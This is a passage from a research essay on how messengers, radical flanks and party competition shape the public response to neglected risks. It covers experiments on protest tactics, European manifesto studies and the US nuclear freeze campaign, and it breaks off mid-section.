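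Republicans and independents found the Republican correction most persuasive. Its effect on whether they thought climate change was serious was up to 15% greater than that of the same correction from scientists. Democrats also agreed more with climate science when a Republican corrected the article than when a Democrat did. This fits the argument about Nixon and China that a position is more persuasive when it is unusual for the person taking it. Corrections from Democratic politicians were much less effective, but still slightly better than no correction.

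In July 2018, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland gave 1,850 people an appeal for action on climate change that stressed either environmental damage or threats to national security (*The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, 2019). The appeal was attributed to climate scientists, military leaders, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders or nobody. When it was attributed to military leaders, people were more likely to see climate change as a threat to national security, even if the text was about droughts and wildfires. Naming military leaders did not change how serious an environmental threat people thought it was.

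Some messengers seemed to increase doubt. In The Conversation's *Climate scientists may not be the best communicators of climate threats*, Palm and Bolsen report that Republicans who read a national security appeal from Democratic leaders became less likely to believe in climate change and more likely to think that climate information was politically motivated. This would be the most worrying kind of result for an emerging risk, because the messenger made people doubt the danger itself. But Democrats who read an appeal from climate scientists became less likely to believe that scientists agreed, and dislike of the speaker can hardly explain that result.

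Some of the experiment's significant results may also be due to chance. With four named sources, two versions of the appeal and seven questions, it allows 56 comparisons with an appeal that has no named source. At the usual 5% threshold, about three of these would look significant by chance alone, even without separate tests for Republicans and Democrats. The military result on national security appeared with both versions of the appeal (*p* = .04 and *p* = .01), so it is more credible than a finding that appeared once. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) is another reason not to expect too much from choosing the right speaker.

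### Forgetting who said it

People sometimes remember a claim after they have forgotten where it came from. For example, a shopper might read in a disreputable magazine that a sweetener is harmful, dismiss the story, and a month later choose another brand because of something they "read somewhere". Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of warnings on fake news, explains that people gradually stop associating the message with the reason for doubting it, so the message becomes more persuasive.

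*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004), a meta-analysis of the available experiments, found that the sleeper effect depends on several conditions, so the harm a poor first messenger does to an issue may not be temporary. Persuasion grew over time when the arguments and the reason for doubting the message had both made a strong impression at first. The increase was larger when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when they learned of the reason for doubt only after receiving it.

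A fringe messenger will often fail to meet these conditions. Listeners usually know who is speaking before they hear the warning, and many will never consider the argument closely enough to remember it. The effect is more likely to help if an anonymous essay impresses an official, who only later learns that a notorious eccentric wrote it. It is less likely to help if journalists mention the eccentric whenever they write about the subject.

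In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, a laboratory study of how people respond to retracted information, participants waited 45 minutes before a test because the researchers expected the immediate effect of a source's credibility to have disappeared by then. A ten-year campaign gives people far more time to forget the speaker, but also far more chances to be reminded.

### Avoiding activists' company

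People can accept a warning and still not want to resemble those who give it. In *The Ironic Impact of Activists*, Bashir, Lockwood and colleagues (2013) studied this problem by looking at reactions to feminists and environmentalists. Participants tended to see typical activists as militant and eccentric, and were reluctant to associate with them. They were also less willing to adopt environmentally friendly habits when the advocate was a typical activist than when the advocate did not fit the stereotype.

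Berger and Heath (2008), in *Who Drives Divergence?*, found a similar reluctance where nobody was campaigning. In one of their seven studies, university students had been wearing a wristband. When students from the "geeky" dormitory next door began to wear it too, the original wearers started giving it up. The wristband now risked giving other people the wrong idea about the wearer.

People might drop a view about an emerging risk for the same reason. But a wristband is easy to give up, and people choose such things partly to show who they are. An engineer who thinks a bridge is about to collapse has much stronger reasons to speak, even if people they dislike are giving the same warning. Berger and Heath's result is therefore better evidence about casual public opinion than about specialists with a professional duty to warn.

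The fear of association may also be exaggerated. *Reasonable or radical?* (2025), a study of how Germans see different kinds of climate activist, reports that both the public and the activists have biased beliefs about what other people think. If people hold back a warning because they fear others' reactions, as Kuran and Sunstein suggest, misjudging those reactions could keep them silent even when most others would welcome their endorsement.

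### The cost of extreme protest

Activists can also make themselves unpopular on purpose to attract attention. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, an early version of work by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, notes that blocking traffic, damaging property and using inflammatory language are effective ways to gain publicity. But in three experiments with animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests, such tactics reduced support for the movement because people felt they had less in common with the protesters.

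The published version (2020) called this trade-off the "activist's dilemma" and included six experiments. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, extreme protests reduced people's identification with left-wing causes and with the anti-abortion movement, so the effect does not seem to depend on whether a movement is left-wing or right-wing.

A protest can increase attention to an issue while reducing agreement with the people who raised it, though it may not reduce agreement about the danger. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes newer research in which extreme climate protests made people dislike the groups responsible but may have increased concern about climate change. The overall effect on an issue could therefore depend on whether people need to like a campaign before their government will act on its warning.

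### Radical flanks

The sociologist Herbert Haines began the systematic study of radical flank effects with the American civil rights movement. In a 1984 paper on the movement's funding from 1957 to 1970, he found that moderate organisations received much more money from outside supporters as militant groups became prominent. He argued that the militants had made the moderates more attractive to white donors, who could support change by funding people they found easier to deal with.

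*Radical Flank Effects*, a later encyclopedia entry by Haines, defines radicals and moderates by how far outside audiences see their aims, language and tactics as legitimate. By that definition, a group can be radical in one decade and moderate in the next without changing its programme.

Funding records cannot easily show that the militants caused the increase, because moderate groups were also winning court cases and changing laws, which might have attracted donors anyway. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, add that the causation may be reversed, with a group adopting radical tactics because a moderate rival already attracts most of the attention and support.

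They therefore ran two experiments in which everyone read about two groups in the same movement. One group was described as making either moderate or radical demands and using either moderate or radical tactics. The other group always had the same moderate description.

The first experiment had 1,116 participants and concerned animal rights. The moderate demand was better conditions on factory farms, and the radical demand was an end to all use of animals. In the radical tactics version, activists blocked traffic and covered streets and delivery trucks with blood and entrails. The second experiment had 1,656 participants and concerned climate change. The radical group wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, threw stones and bottles at the cars of oil company employees, or both.

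In both experiments, radical tactics by one group increased support for the moderate group. On a seven-point scale, average support for the moderate animal rights group rose from 5.01 to 5.25. Support for the moderate climate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100. People regarded the moderates as less radical by comparison and identified with them more. These effects did not differ by party, although Republicans supported the groups less overall.

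The gain was small in both experiments, with a Cohen's *d* of about 0.14. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. About 54% of the time, a randomly chosen person who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly than a randomly chosen person who had not. With a *d* of 0.5, the figure would be about 64%.

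Radical demands helped the moderates much less than radical tactics did. They slightly increased identification with the moderate animal rights group but did not significantly increase support for it, and they had no significant effect on the moderates in the climate experiment. But in the animal rights experiment, radical demands cut support for the group that made them from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the loss from radical tactics.

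The distinction between radical demands and radical tactics matters for emerging risks because their early champions are often radical only in their demands. For example, a retired chemist who writes polite letters calling for a worldwide ban on a substance has radical demands but moderate tactics. In these experiments, that combination made the messenger unpopular and did little to help anyone else.

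*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) also looked at what happens to the radicals. In one experiment, 485 British participants read a fictional news article about students protesting against a university's plan to offer less sustainable food. In another, 455 Americans read about a campaign against fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas, in Uintah County. Each article described two peaceful groups, two violent groups or one of each. Comparing views of the same group across these versions shows how its reputation depended on the other group in the article.

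In Britain, support for the peaceful group was half a standard deviation higher when the other group was violent (*d* = 0.50). The violent group did not lose significant support by being compared with the peaceful one. In the United States, support for the peaceful group rose by an amount that could easily be chance (*d* = 0.16), while the violent group lost a good deal of support compared with an identical group in an entirely violent movement (*d* = 0.54). The peaceful group did gain support among Americans who already sympathised with environmental causes, but the effect did not differ significantly between sympathisers and others.

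Attempts to repeat these findings have had mixed results. *Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans and found almost no effect (*d* = 0.03). This result makes a true effect of 0.50 unlikely among similar people, but it does not rule out an effect of 0.14, which would take around 1,600 participants to detect reliably. Kane's participants were also less conservative than the British ones, and a smaller share were women.

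A much larger experiment in Austria suggests that the moderates' own behaviour matters. *They’re going too far* used 1,407 adults and a version of the climate scenario that Simpson and colleagues had written. This time the moderate group either endorsed the other group's actions or publicly distanced itself from them. The average scores for support were:

| | Moderates endorse the other group | Moderates distance themselves |
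|---|---|---|
| The other group is moderate | 3.84 | 3.72 |
| The other group is radical | 3.96 | 4.60 |

The presence of radicals increased support for the moderates only when the moderates rejected the radicals' tactics (*d* = 0.48). When the moderates endorsed those tactics, the difference in support was too small to distinguish from chance (*d* = 0.07). They did not lose support even then, which suggests that guilt by association may be weaker than campaigners often fear.

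Across the experiments, the effect of a radical group on support for its moderate neighbour looks like this:

| Experiment | People compared | Effect on the moderates (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | 0.14 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | 0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, Britain | 319 | 0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, United States | 305 | 0.16, not significant |
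| Kane, United States | 127 | 0.03, not significant |
| *They’re going too far*, moderates distance themselves | about 700 | 0.48 |
| *They’re going too far*, moderates endorse the radicals | about 700 | 0.07, not significant |

None of these estimates is negative. A small positive effect, larger when the moderates make their disagreement plain, would fit most of them.

### Real protests

In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, Ostarek and colleagues (2024) studied the question outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people before and after the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional environmental group, and to support it more.

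The survey studied real protests, and the change lasted longer than the few minutes of a typical experiment. But nobody randomly assigned people to hear about Just Stop Oil. Someone who began following climate news that month for another reason might have learned more about both Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth. The survey would then show the same link even if the protests had not helped Friends of the Earth.

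Lukas Mayrhofer and colleagues studied a longer period in Germany, where the group Last Generation became known for gluing its members to roads. According to WWTF (2026), a Viennese research fund, they used language models to classify 2,376 news articles and more than 225,000 reader comments from two years. When coverage of Last Generation increased, support for the more moderate Fridays for Future rose in news articles and in comments on left-leaning sites, but fell in comments on right-leaning sites. Commenters are probably not typical readers, but the result suggests that an average can hide opposite reactions. Simpson and colleagues, however, found no such split between American parties.

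Studies of elections are less encouraging for moderates. Dasch and colleagues cite research in which Green parties received fewer votes near sites of environmental sabotage, and other work linking violent protest in the 1960s to more white votes for the Republicans. Together with Haines's funding figures, this means the militancy of the 1960s may have brought moderate civil rights groups more donations while losing their political allies votes. A foundation can choose which organisation to fund, but a voter has to choose between parties and may blame one for the whole movement.

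A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in Climate Matters' *How (radical) protest affects publics*, also found effects in both directions and few cases of no change.

### The first champion's position

Most of these disagreements make more sense when one considers which group's popularity the researchers measured. Extreme tactics nearly always make the group using them less popular, but they can make a second group more popular if people see it as separate and more reasonable. Simpson and colleagues suggest that this benefit could shrink or become a loss if an opponent persuades people that the two groups are the same.

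The first champion of an emerging risk may be the only organisation working on it, which leaves people who dislike that organisation with no moderate group to support instead. Someone who wants action on a new disease but dislikes the only campaign about it can join anyway or do nothing. The experiments on extreme protest are closer to this situation than the experiments on radical flanks.

This may also explain why Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics did not reduce people's willingness to eat less meat or their support for climate policies. Feinberg and colleagues, by contrast, found that extreme protest did reduce support for causes. Everyone in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues had also read about a moderate group, so they could reject the radicals without rejecting the issue.

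A moderate group might still form later and benefit from the comparison. The Austrian results suggest that it should say openly where it disagrees with the first champion. That could be awkward if the first champion's supporters are also the new group's most likely volunteers, and a survey of the general public would not show this problem.

Opinions about a new danger may also respond differently from opinions about animal rights or climate change, on which most adults already had views. A single article could move people more on an unfamiliar subject because they have fewer existing beliefs to weigh against it, but the effect might also wear off faster. Almost all of these participants were ordinary members of the public, while the response to an emerging risk often depends on a few hundred specialists and officials who know much more about the people involved.

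People's answers to researchers only weakly predict what they will do. Coppock describes an experiment in which Americans reported liking certain foods less after learning that the other party's president enjoyed them. They may have come to like the foods less, or they may just have been expressing their dislike of the president. *Do Words Matter* (2026) used a measure closer to behaviour. In its second experiment, 1,907 people read about activists and were then asked whether they would give part of the money they had earned to a climate charity. Those who read negative coverage gave slightly less than those who read neutral coverage, but the difference was not statistically significant by conventional standards.

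Almost no one has tested whether it matters which group speaks first. In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, participants read about the radicals before the moderates, as they would if a respected group took up a fringe group's issue. But the gap was only a few minutes, and the researchers suspect that a longer one would make people more likely to carry their bad impression of the radicals over to the moderates. Dasch and colleagues described the peaceful group first. Neither team varied the order or included people who read about the moderate group alone. A respected newcomer can therefore learn from these results whether it is better to follow a radical group than another moderate one, but not whether it would have done better with no predecessor.

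## Issue ownership and what European party records show

Election results and party manifestos show what established parties did once a newcomer began winning votes with an issue they had neglected, which the experiments do not. Most of this research concerns Western Europe, where green parties campaigned on the environment and radical right parties campaigned against immigration. The environment more closely resembles an emerging risk. Immigration is useful mainly as a comparison, because established parties seem to have responded to it quite differently.

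### Why parties avoid each other's issues

The American political scientist John Petrocik set out the theory of issue ownership in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections* (1996). A party earns its reputation on an issue largely through its past attention to that issue. A campaign is too short to change many of these reputations, so candidates do better to make voters think about problems on which their party already has the advantage.

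The theory also predicts that parties will avoid issues that voters trust a competitor to handle better, as Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch explain in *The limits of issue ownership dynamics*. In 2012 the same researchers distinguished competence ownership (voters think the party would handle the problem best) from associative ownership (voters link the party with the problem). A voter might think of the Greens when pollution comes up and still prefer a larger party to run the environment ministry.

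Neither kind of ownership helps a party much while voters consider the issue unimportant. Bélanger and Meguid (2005) argue this in *Issue Salience, Issue Ownership and Issue-Based Vote Choice*, using evidence from Canada. A small party that owns the issue of a neglected danger therefore gains if anyone, even an opponent, draws attention to it. This gives the larger parties a reason to keep quiet about the danger, even if they privately agree with the warning and have nothing against the people who gave it.

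### Accommodation, dismissal and opposition

An established party can also try to take the issue over. Meguid (2005), in *Competition Between Unequals*, argued that established parties affect a newcomer's vote by changing how important its issue seems and who owns it, as well as by moving their own positions. The expected effects are:

| Established party's response | Importance of the issue to voters | Ownership of the issue | Newcomer's vote |
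|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodation | Rises | Moves towards the established party | Falls |
| Dismissal | Falls | Stays the same | Falls |
| Opposition | Rises | Stays with the newcomer, more firmly | Rises |

Accommodation draws attention to the issue but offers voters a similar policy from a party more likely to govern. Opposition helps the newcomer, but a party may still choose it because it can hurt a competitor. For example, a left-wing party might loudly attack a radical right newcomer because most of the newcomer's votes would otherwise go to the conservatives. Older theories assumed that a new party's vote depended only on the parties closest to it.

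A niche party can lose votes because larger parties dismiss its issue or because one of them adopts it, but the consequences for the issue are nearly opposite. The British Greens lost votes in the second way. According to *Why New Political Parties Sizzle or Fizzle* (2008), a summary of Meguid's later book, they won 14.9% of the vote in the 1989 European Parliament elections, after which Labour and the Conservatives both tried to look as green as possible. Labour eventually took over the issue and the Greens declined steadily, so the Green vote was a misleading measure of how the environmental cause was doing.

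Meguid tested the theory on green and radical right votes in 17 Western European countries from 1970 to 2000. The responses of established parties explained the newcomers' results better than electoral rules or social conditions did. This would help explain some large differences between similar countries. The German Greens peaked at 8.3% in this period, while the Danish Greens never passed 1.4%, even though Denmark was just as environmentally friendly (Meguid 2009, *An Analysis of Niche Party Fortunes in Western Europe*). The pattern also held for parties that represent a region or ethnic group. According to *Ethno-Regional Parties Cannot Be Everything to Everyone*, these parties did worse when established parties dismissed or accommodated their issues, and better when established parties opposed them.

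Some of the apparent benefit of ignoring a small party could arise because established parties dismiss the newcomers they already expect to fail.

More recent research finds accommodation less effective against radical right parties. Several analyses found that these parties gained votes when established parties moved towards them on immigration. In a Danish survey experiment by Frederik Hjorth and Martin Vinæs Larsen, however, a centre-left party that became stricter on immigration gained support overall, winning some radical right voters while losing other voters to parties further left. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since Meguid expects accommodation to work less well once a newcomer has built a loyal following. Germany's Christian Democrats have become more restrictive in the hope of winning voters back from the radical right Alternative für Deutschland, but The Loop's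 *How voter availability shapes parties' policy priorities* describes those voters as largely out of reach.

### How established parties responded to radical right and green success

While these studies cover what happens to the newcomer, Abou-Chadi's *Niche Party Success and Mainstream Party Policy Shifts* covers what happens to its issue. It compares how established parties' manifestos changed after a newcomer did well.

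Green parties have stronger ownership of the environment than radical right parties have of immigration. In six countries, 42% of people who thought the environment was one of the two most important problems named a green party as the most competent to deal with it. Only 16% of people who said the same of immigration named a radical right party. If a large party's speeches convince more voters that one of these is the country's main problem, and those voters judge competence as the existing ones do, speeches about the environment are much more likely to help the newcomer than speeches about immigration.

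The type of issue matters too. Few people oppose a clean environment, so the environment is mostly a valence issue, and an established party cannot easily win votes by taking a different side. Immigration is more positional. Some voters want both a generous welfare state and strict immigration rules. They usually vote for the left because they care more about economics, but a conservative party might win them over by making immigration more prominent.

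Abou-Chadi therefore expected radical right success to make established parties more restrictive on immigration and to make them discuss it more. He expected Green success to leave their environmental positions unchanged but make them discuss the environment less. He also expected parties further to the right to react more strongly in both cases, and parties that had just lost votes to react more strongly to the radical right.

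The data came from the Manifesto Project, whose coders divide each manifesto into short statements and assign every statement to one of 56 categories. The sample contained 521 manifestos from established parties in 16 Western European countries between 1980 and 2011. If *r* is the percentage of a manifesto that opposes multiculturalism and *m* is the percentage that supports it, then

attention = *r* + *m*

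position = (*r* − *m*) / (*r* + *m*)

Position runs from −1, when every relevant statement is favourable, to +1, when every one is hostile. A manifesto with 3% hostile and 1% favourable statements scores 4 for attention and 0.5 for position. The environmental measures work the same way, with statements in favour of industrial productivity counted as the opposite of statements in favour of environmental protection.

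The table gives the estimated change in an established party's next manifesto for each additional percentage point the newcomer won at the previous election.

| Newcomer | Change in position | Change in attention, as a percentage of the manifesto |
|---|---|---|
| Radical right | 0.032 towards restriction | +0.085 |
| Green | 0.030 away from environmental protection, not significant | −0.456 |

If a radical right party's vote rose by 10 percentage points, an established party would move about 0.3 towards restriction, roughly a sixth of the full scale, but the share of its manifesto given to the subject would grow by less than 1 percentage point. If a green party's vote rose by 5 points, the share of an established party's manifesto given to the environment would fall by about 2.3 points, though the data are consistent with a fall of anywhere from 0.7 to 3.9 points.

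Most of the other predictions held. Conservative parties reacted more strongly to both radical-right and green newcomers, although centre-left parties also became more restrictive on immigration and wrote less about the environment. Recent losses made parties more responsive to the radical right but not to green parties, presumably because a struggling party doesn't benefit from an issue that another party owns.

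Events may matter at least as much as newcomers. Other things being equal, manifestos gave about 1.9% more of their space to the environment after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster. A gain of about four points for the greens would cancel that out. But this compares manifestos from before and after the disaster, so the figure includes the effect of anything else that changed around the same time.

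### Can the manifestos show cause and effect?

To separate the effect of a newcomer's success from other explanations, Abou-Chadi compared each party only with itself at other elections, a method called party fixed effects. Permanent differences between countries or parties, such as a country's long-standing attachment to its forests, therefore could not produce the result. The analysis also accounted for the party's previous manifesto, its size and whether it was in government, along with immigration levels or national income.

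Causation could still run the other way if established parties' manifestos help or hurt the newcomers. Abou-Chadi found that an established party's position on either issue did not predict the newcomer's next result, but that greater attention to immigration was followed by more votes for the radical right. Radical right success may therefore not cause established parties to pay more attention to immigration, and the change in their position is the more reliable finding.

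Public opinion is another possible cause. If voters turn against immigration, the radical right will probably gain votes and other parties will become stricter on it, even if they ignore the radical right. Abou-Chadi thinks this is much less of a problem for the environmental result, because it is hard to imagine what would both raise the green vote and lower other parties' interest in the environment.

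However, the vote and the manifesto come from different elections, usually several years apart. An oil spill might frighten voters into supporting the Greens at one election and be forgotten by the next, when every other party would write less about the environment. The Greens' success would then appear to have made the other parties write less, when the real reason was that people had stopped worrying. Controlling for the previous manifesto only partly solves this problem.

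### The opposite result for green parties

In *Going green*, Spoon, Hobolt and de Vries (2013) used data from the same manifesto project for 19 Western European countries from 1980 to 2010. They found that other parties gave the environment more attention when green parties did well. They argue that a party's response depends on how many votes it stands to lose to the Greens, and on whether political and economic conditions make the environment a likely vote winner.

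The two studies measure attention differently. Spoon and colleagues counted only statements in favour of environmental protection, whereas Abou-Chadi's main measure also included statements about productivity. A party could therefore appear to lose interest in the environment by saying less about productivity. But this probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Abou-Chadi repeated the analysis with environmental statements alone and still found that attention fell.

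Party fixed effects are a likelier reason, because Spoon and colleagues did not use them. An invented example shows how much difference they can make:

| | Green vote | Attention in the conservative party's next manifesto |
|---|---|---|
| Country A, earlier election | 8% | 9% |
| Country A, later election | 10% | 8% |
| Country B, earlier election | 1% | 4% |
| Country B, later election | 3% | 3% |

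Conservative parties pay more attention to the environment in the country where the Greens are stronger, but within each country their attention falls as the Greens grow. The difference between the countries could exist simply because people in Country A care more about the environment, which would raise both Green support and conservative attention.

Following each party over time is the better way to learn what an established party does after the Greens gain votes, but it can miss lasting changes in a country. If decades of green campaigning had made Country A permanently more concerned about the environment, fixed effects would remove that difference from the analysis, along with everything else that stays constant. A new party could lead its competitors to say less about the environment at the next election and still make the whole country more concerned about it in the long run.

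The researchers also disagree about whether to take account of public concern. Spoon and colleagues did, which helps with the problem of the forgotten oil spill. Abou-Chadi left it out because parties influence what the public worries about, and because the European survey question on it was asked only three times between 1979 and 2001. Neither choice is clearly right. The evidence that green success silenced other parties is strong enough to show that votes for an outsider don't always push an issue forward, but not that they usually hold it back.

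The environment may also have become less of a valence issue since these studies ended. *Far right against green* (2025) describes protest movements such as the Yellow Vests in France, and recent elections in which cities supported green politics while rural areas turned to far-right parties. If voters now disagree about the goal itself, established parties have more to gain from taking a side, and the success of green parties might lead them to talk about the environment instead of avoiding it.

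### Who raises a neglected issue

Established parties' caution may also explain why outsiders so often raise an issue first. Hobolt and de Vries (2015), in *Issue entrepreneurship and multiparty competition*, define an issue entrepreneur as a party that campaigns on a neglected issue and takes a position well away from the mainstream. They expected parties that were losing under the existing terms of competition to do this. A party that regularly joins coalition governments could annoy its partners by raising a divisive new subject, whereas a party that nobody would invite into government has little to lose.

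They tested this on European integration, using experts' assessments of 160 parties in 14 Western European countries between 1984 and 2006. Each party's score was the importance it gave to the European Union, on a scale from 1 to 5, multiplied by how much more sceptical of the EU it was than the average party. A party that gave the EU an importance of 4 and was 2 points more sceptical than average would score 8.

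Parties that had never governed scored 1.33 points higher than parties in government, after adjusting for size. Opposition parties that had governed before scored almost the same as those in office (a difference of 0.01). Being out of power was therefore not enough to make a party take the risk. Parties also scored higher if they had recently lost votes or stood far from the average party on economic questions.

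Outsiders were selective about what they raised. According to Hobolt and de Vries, parties promoted the European issue more when their position was close to the average voter's. The method may account for part of this link, because both measures use the party's position on Europe. Internal disagreement also discouraged parties that were losing under the existing terms from promoting the issue, but made little difference to other parties.

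An outsider party's issue may therefore do well partly because it already had some public support. Messengers who are not running for office, such as an amateur astronomer worried about asteroids, have much less reason to pick a popular issue, so this bias should be smaller for them.

The measure of entrepreneurship has weaknesses. Experts assessed the parties in only seven of the years, and Hobolt and de Vries estimated the rest by assuming steady change between assessments, though the main results held when they left those years out. The score also counts only scepticism about the EU as a departure from the mainstream, so an unusually pro-EU party could not count as an entrepreneur.

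### Public concern as effect and cause

An established party that adopts an outsider's position may make the public more concerned about the issue. In surveys from 15 elections in eight European countries between 2001 and 2011, people were more likely to name immigration as one of their country's most important problems when the radical right party devoted more of its manifesto to the issue. They were also more likely to do so when the main centre-right or centre-left party's position on immigration was closer to the radical right's.

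The size of the second effect depended on how much the radical right talked about immigration. When immigration took up less than 2% of the radical-right party's manifesto, a person had about a 6% chance of naming it if the centre-right party took an identical position, and about a 2% chance if the two parties were a typical distance apart. When it took up 15%, the chance was about 39% with identical positions. On these figures, an established party's agreement does little to make the public name an issue that its original champion hardly mentions.

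This is weaker evidence about accommodation than it first appears, because the analysis measured how close the parties were, and a conservative party that had always been strict on immigration would count as close without having moved. How far the centre-right party had moved since the previous election had no significant link with public concern. Closeness also did not make people like the radical right party more, which suggests that an issue can gain importance without its first champion becoming popular.

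Parties may be following the public. In *Explaining Europe's transformed electoral landscape*, Dennison and Kriesi (2023) studied immigration, unemployment and the environment in 28 European countries from 2005 to 2019. When more people named immigration as one of the two most important issues, radical right parties gained votes and the main conservative and social democratic parties lost them. Green parties likewise gained votes when more people were concerned about the environment. How much parties wrote about these issues was less strongly and less consistently linked to their votes.

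Public concern in turn followed conditions in the country. A one-standard-deviation rise in the unemployment rate increased the share of people naming unemployment by about 17 percentage points, and a similar rise in immigration increased the share naming immigration by about 8 points. Unusually warm weather had a much smaller effect, under 1 point, which disappeared once Dennison and Kriesi accounted for Europe-wide trends. Concern can change very fast, as in Germany, where the share naming immigration rose from under 10% to over 80% in about two years.

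Dennison and Kriesi conclude that public concern affects what parties emphasise more than party emphasis affects public concern. Their evidence is strongest on immigration. On the environment, what parties wrote predicted public concern better than the temperature did, although a stricter test did not settle which came first. Their data were also less able to detect parties' influence, because they had surveys roughly every six months but manifestos only once per election, which would miss any change in a party's emphasis between elections.

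Emerging risks may be more like the environment than like unemployment. People who lose their jobs do not need a party to point it out, but nobody has experienced a disaster that has not happened. The public has to learn of the danger from someone, so the first people to raise it could matter more than they did for immigration or jobs.

Small parties probably reach the public partly through news coverage, which manifestos do not measure. *Field of greens* (2025) has begun to address this by studying how niche and mainstream parties compete over issues in the news. *Electoral campaign effects* (2026) examines the more basic question of whether emphasising particular issues in a campaign affects a party's success at all.

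### Two-party systems and issues without a party

Some of this should apply where two parties dominate. *The strategies of party competition* extends Meguid's three responses to any pair of parties, at local as well as national level. The British Greens won 14.9% of the vote but no seats in 1989, yet both major parties courted their voters. An outsider can therefore get a response without a realistic chance of office, but it needs enough voters whom a major party fears losing, as Perot had in the United States.

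Opposition can be tactical in a two-party system as well. *Why New Political Parties Sizzle or Fizzle* recounts that in the 2000 American presidential election, a Republican group paid for television advertisements praising the environmental record of Ralph Nader, the Green candidate, because most of Nader's votes were coming from Democrats. The advertisements publicized an outsider's issue, but the group that paid for them came no closer to adopting it.

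An opposition party in a multiparty system may avoid a new issue to remain an acceptable coalition partner. This argument does not apply in a two-party system, where the party out of power has no partners to offend and has a strong reason to find an issue that divides the government's supporters. American scholars have used this incentive to explain how slavery, racial segregation and abortion became party issues. A major party might therefore take up an outsider's warning sooner in the United States than in the Netherlands, but the issue would be more likely to become one party's cause, as climate change later did.

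A more important difference is that when an issue has no party behind it, established parties can discuss it without losing votes to its champions. They have a reason to avoid the environment because concerned voters can vote green instead. Nobody can vote for an unknown virologist or a campaign group that does not stand for election, although the public may associate them with a danger and may even think them the most competent to deal with it. The main reason for the silence that Abou-Chadi found would therefore be missing.

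Unelected outsiders have less power than parties to force a response. A virologist cannot threaten to take 5% of the vote in marginal seats, so politicians can dismiss the warning with little political risk until an outbreak occurs. The European results therefore give no reason to expect parties to avoid an issue because an unelected outsider raised it, and little reason to expect them to take it up. All of these studies measure a new party's votes or its place in the party system, and none compares an issue that a disreputable party raised with a similar issue that a respected party raised.

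### From manifestos to policy

Writing about a danger in a manifesto commits a party to very little. Leinaweaver and Thomson (2015), in *Greener governments*, ask under what conditions parties' attention to the environment affects what governments do. It may have no effect if, for example, a minister lacks the authority to act alone or a coalition partner objects. A party can also give an issue less space because it has already passed the law it promised, in which case the manifesto would show declining interest just as policy changed.

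The British Conservatives show how far a party's emphasis on an issue can diverge from its policy. In opposition, David Cameron made the environment part of his effort to modernise the party, with the slogan "Vote Blue, Go Green". This was fairly safe while parties were competing over who cared more about a goal that almost everyone shared. Once Cameron was prime minister, the cost of environmental measures became disputed, and in 2013 his government cut the levies on household energy bills that paid for some of them.

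## The nuclear freeze campaign, 1979 to 1987

In the early 1980s, American peace activists who had no party of their own persuaded the Democratic Party to adopt their main demand, a nuclear "freeze." Under a freeze, the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons, and each side could check that the other had stopped. The House of Representatives endorsed the idea in 1983 and the Democrats put it in their 1984 platform, but the two governments never negotiated a freeze.

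### From a pacifist demand to a mutual freeze

The defence researcher Randall Forsberg later told WGBH, a Boston public broadcaster, that the United States had only a few hundred local peace groups in the late 1970s, most of them pacifist. Several national organisations, including the Quaker American Friends Service Committee, wanted the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. Forsberg thought they should ask both countries to stop. In December 1979 she told a meeting of anti-nuclear activists that if they made this change, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you", according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

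She was right about public opinion. *The SDI* (Santese, 2023) cites a Gallup poll from June 1981 in which 72% of Americans favoured an agreement with the Soviet Union to build no more nuclear weapons. Most of them can't have got the idea from the campaign, because nine months later 43% of people in a Newsweek poll had still not heard of it (Maar, *A Force to be Reckoned With*). The majority position therefore largely existed before the campaign became well known, and the activists moved towards it. If they had kept their original demand for unilateral disarmament, they would have faced a hostile public, since 82% of Americans opposed it.

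Support for a freeze was never confined to the fringe. Maar notes that President Lyndon Johnson suggested one in the 1960s, and that Senator Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, proposed another in 1979 as an amendment to SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Randall Kehler, who organised the first local votes on the freeze, says in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* that he got the idea from Hatfield. He also understood that Hatfield had got it from religious advisers, who had been discussing it with Forsberg and other peace activists. If so, the idea passed from activists to a senator and then to a different group of activists. The activists, however, did far more than Hatfield to publicise it.

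### The pursuit of respectability

Forsberg and a fellow activist, George Sommaripa, wrote a plan for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would first win over peace organisations, then major interest groups, then "Middle America" through public education, and only then enter electoral politics. Kehler explains that the more experienced organisers expected to lose badly in Washington if they arrived without support around the country.

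The freeze organisers also chose their image carefully. At their first national conference, in March 1981, some activists wanted to criticise American militarism in general, but the conference kept to the freeze. The organisers turned down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and put their headquarters in St. Louis, in the Midwest. Bradford Martin (2011), in *Calling to Halt*, quotes Forsberg as wanting the movement to be "very middle class".

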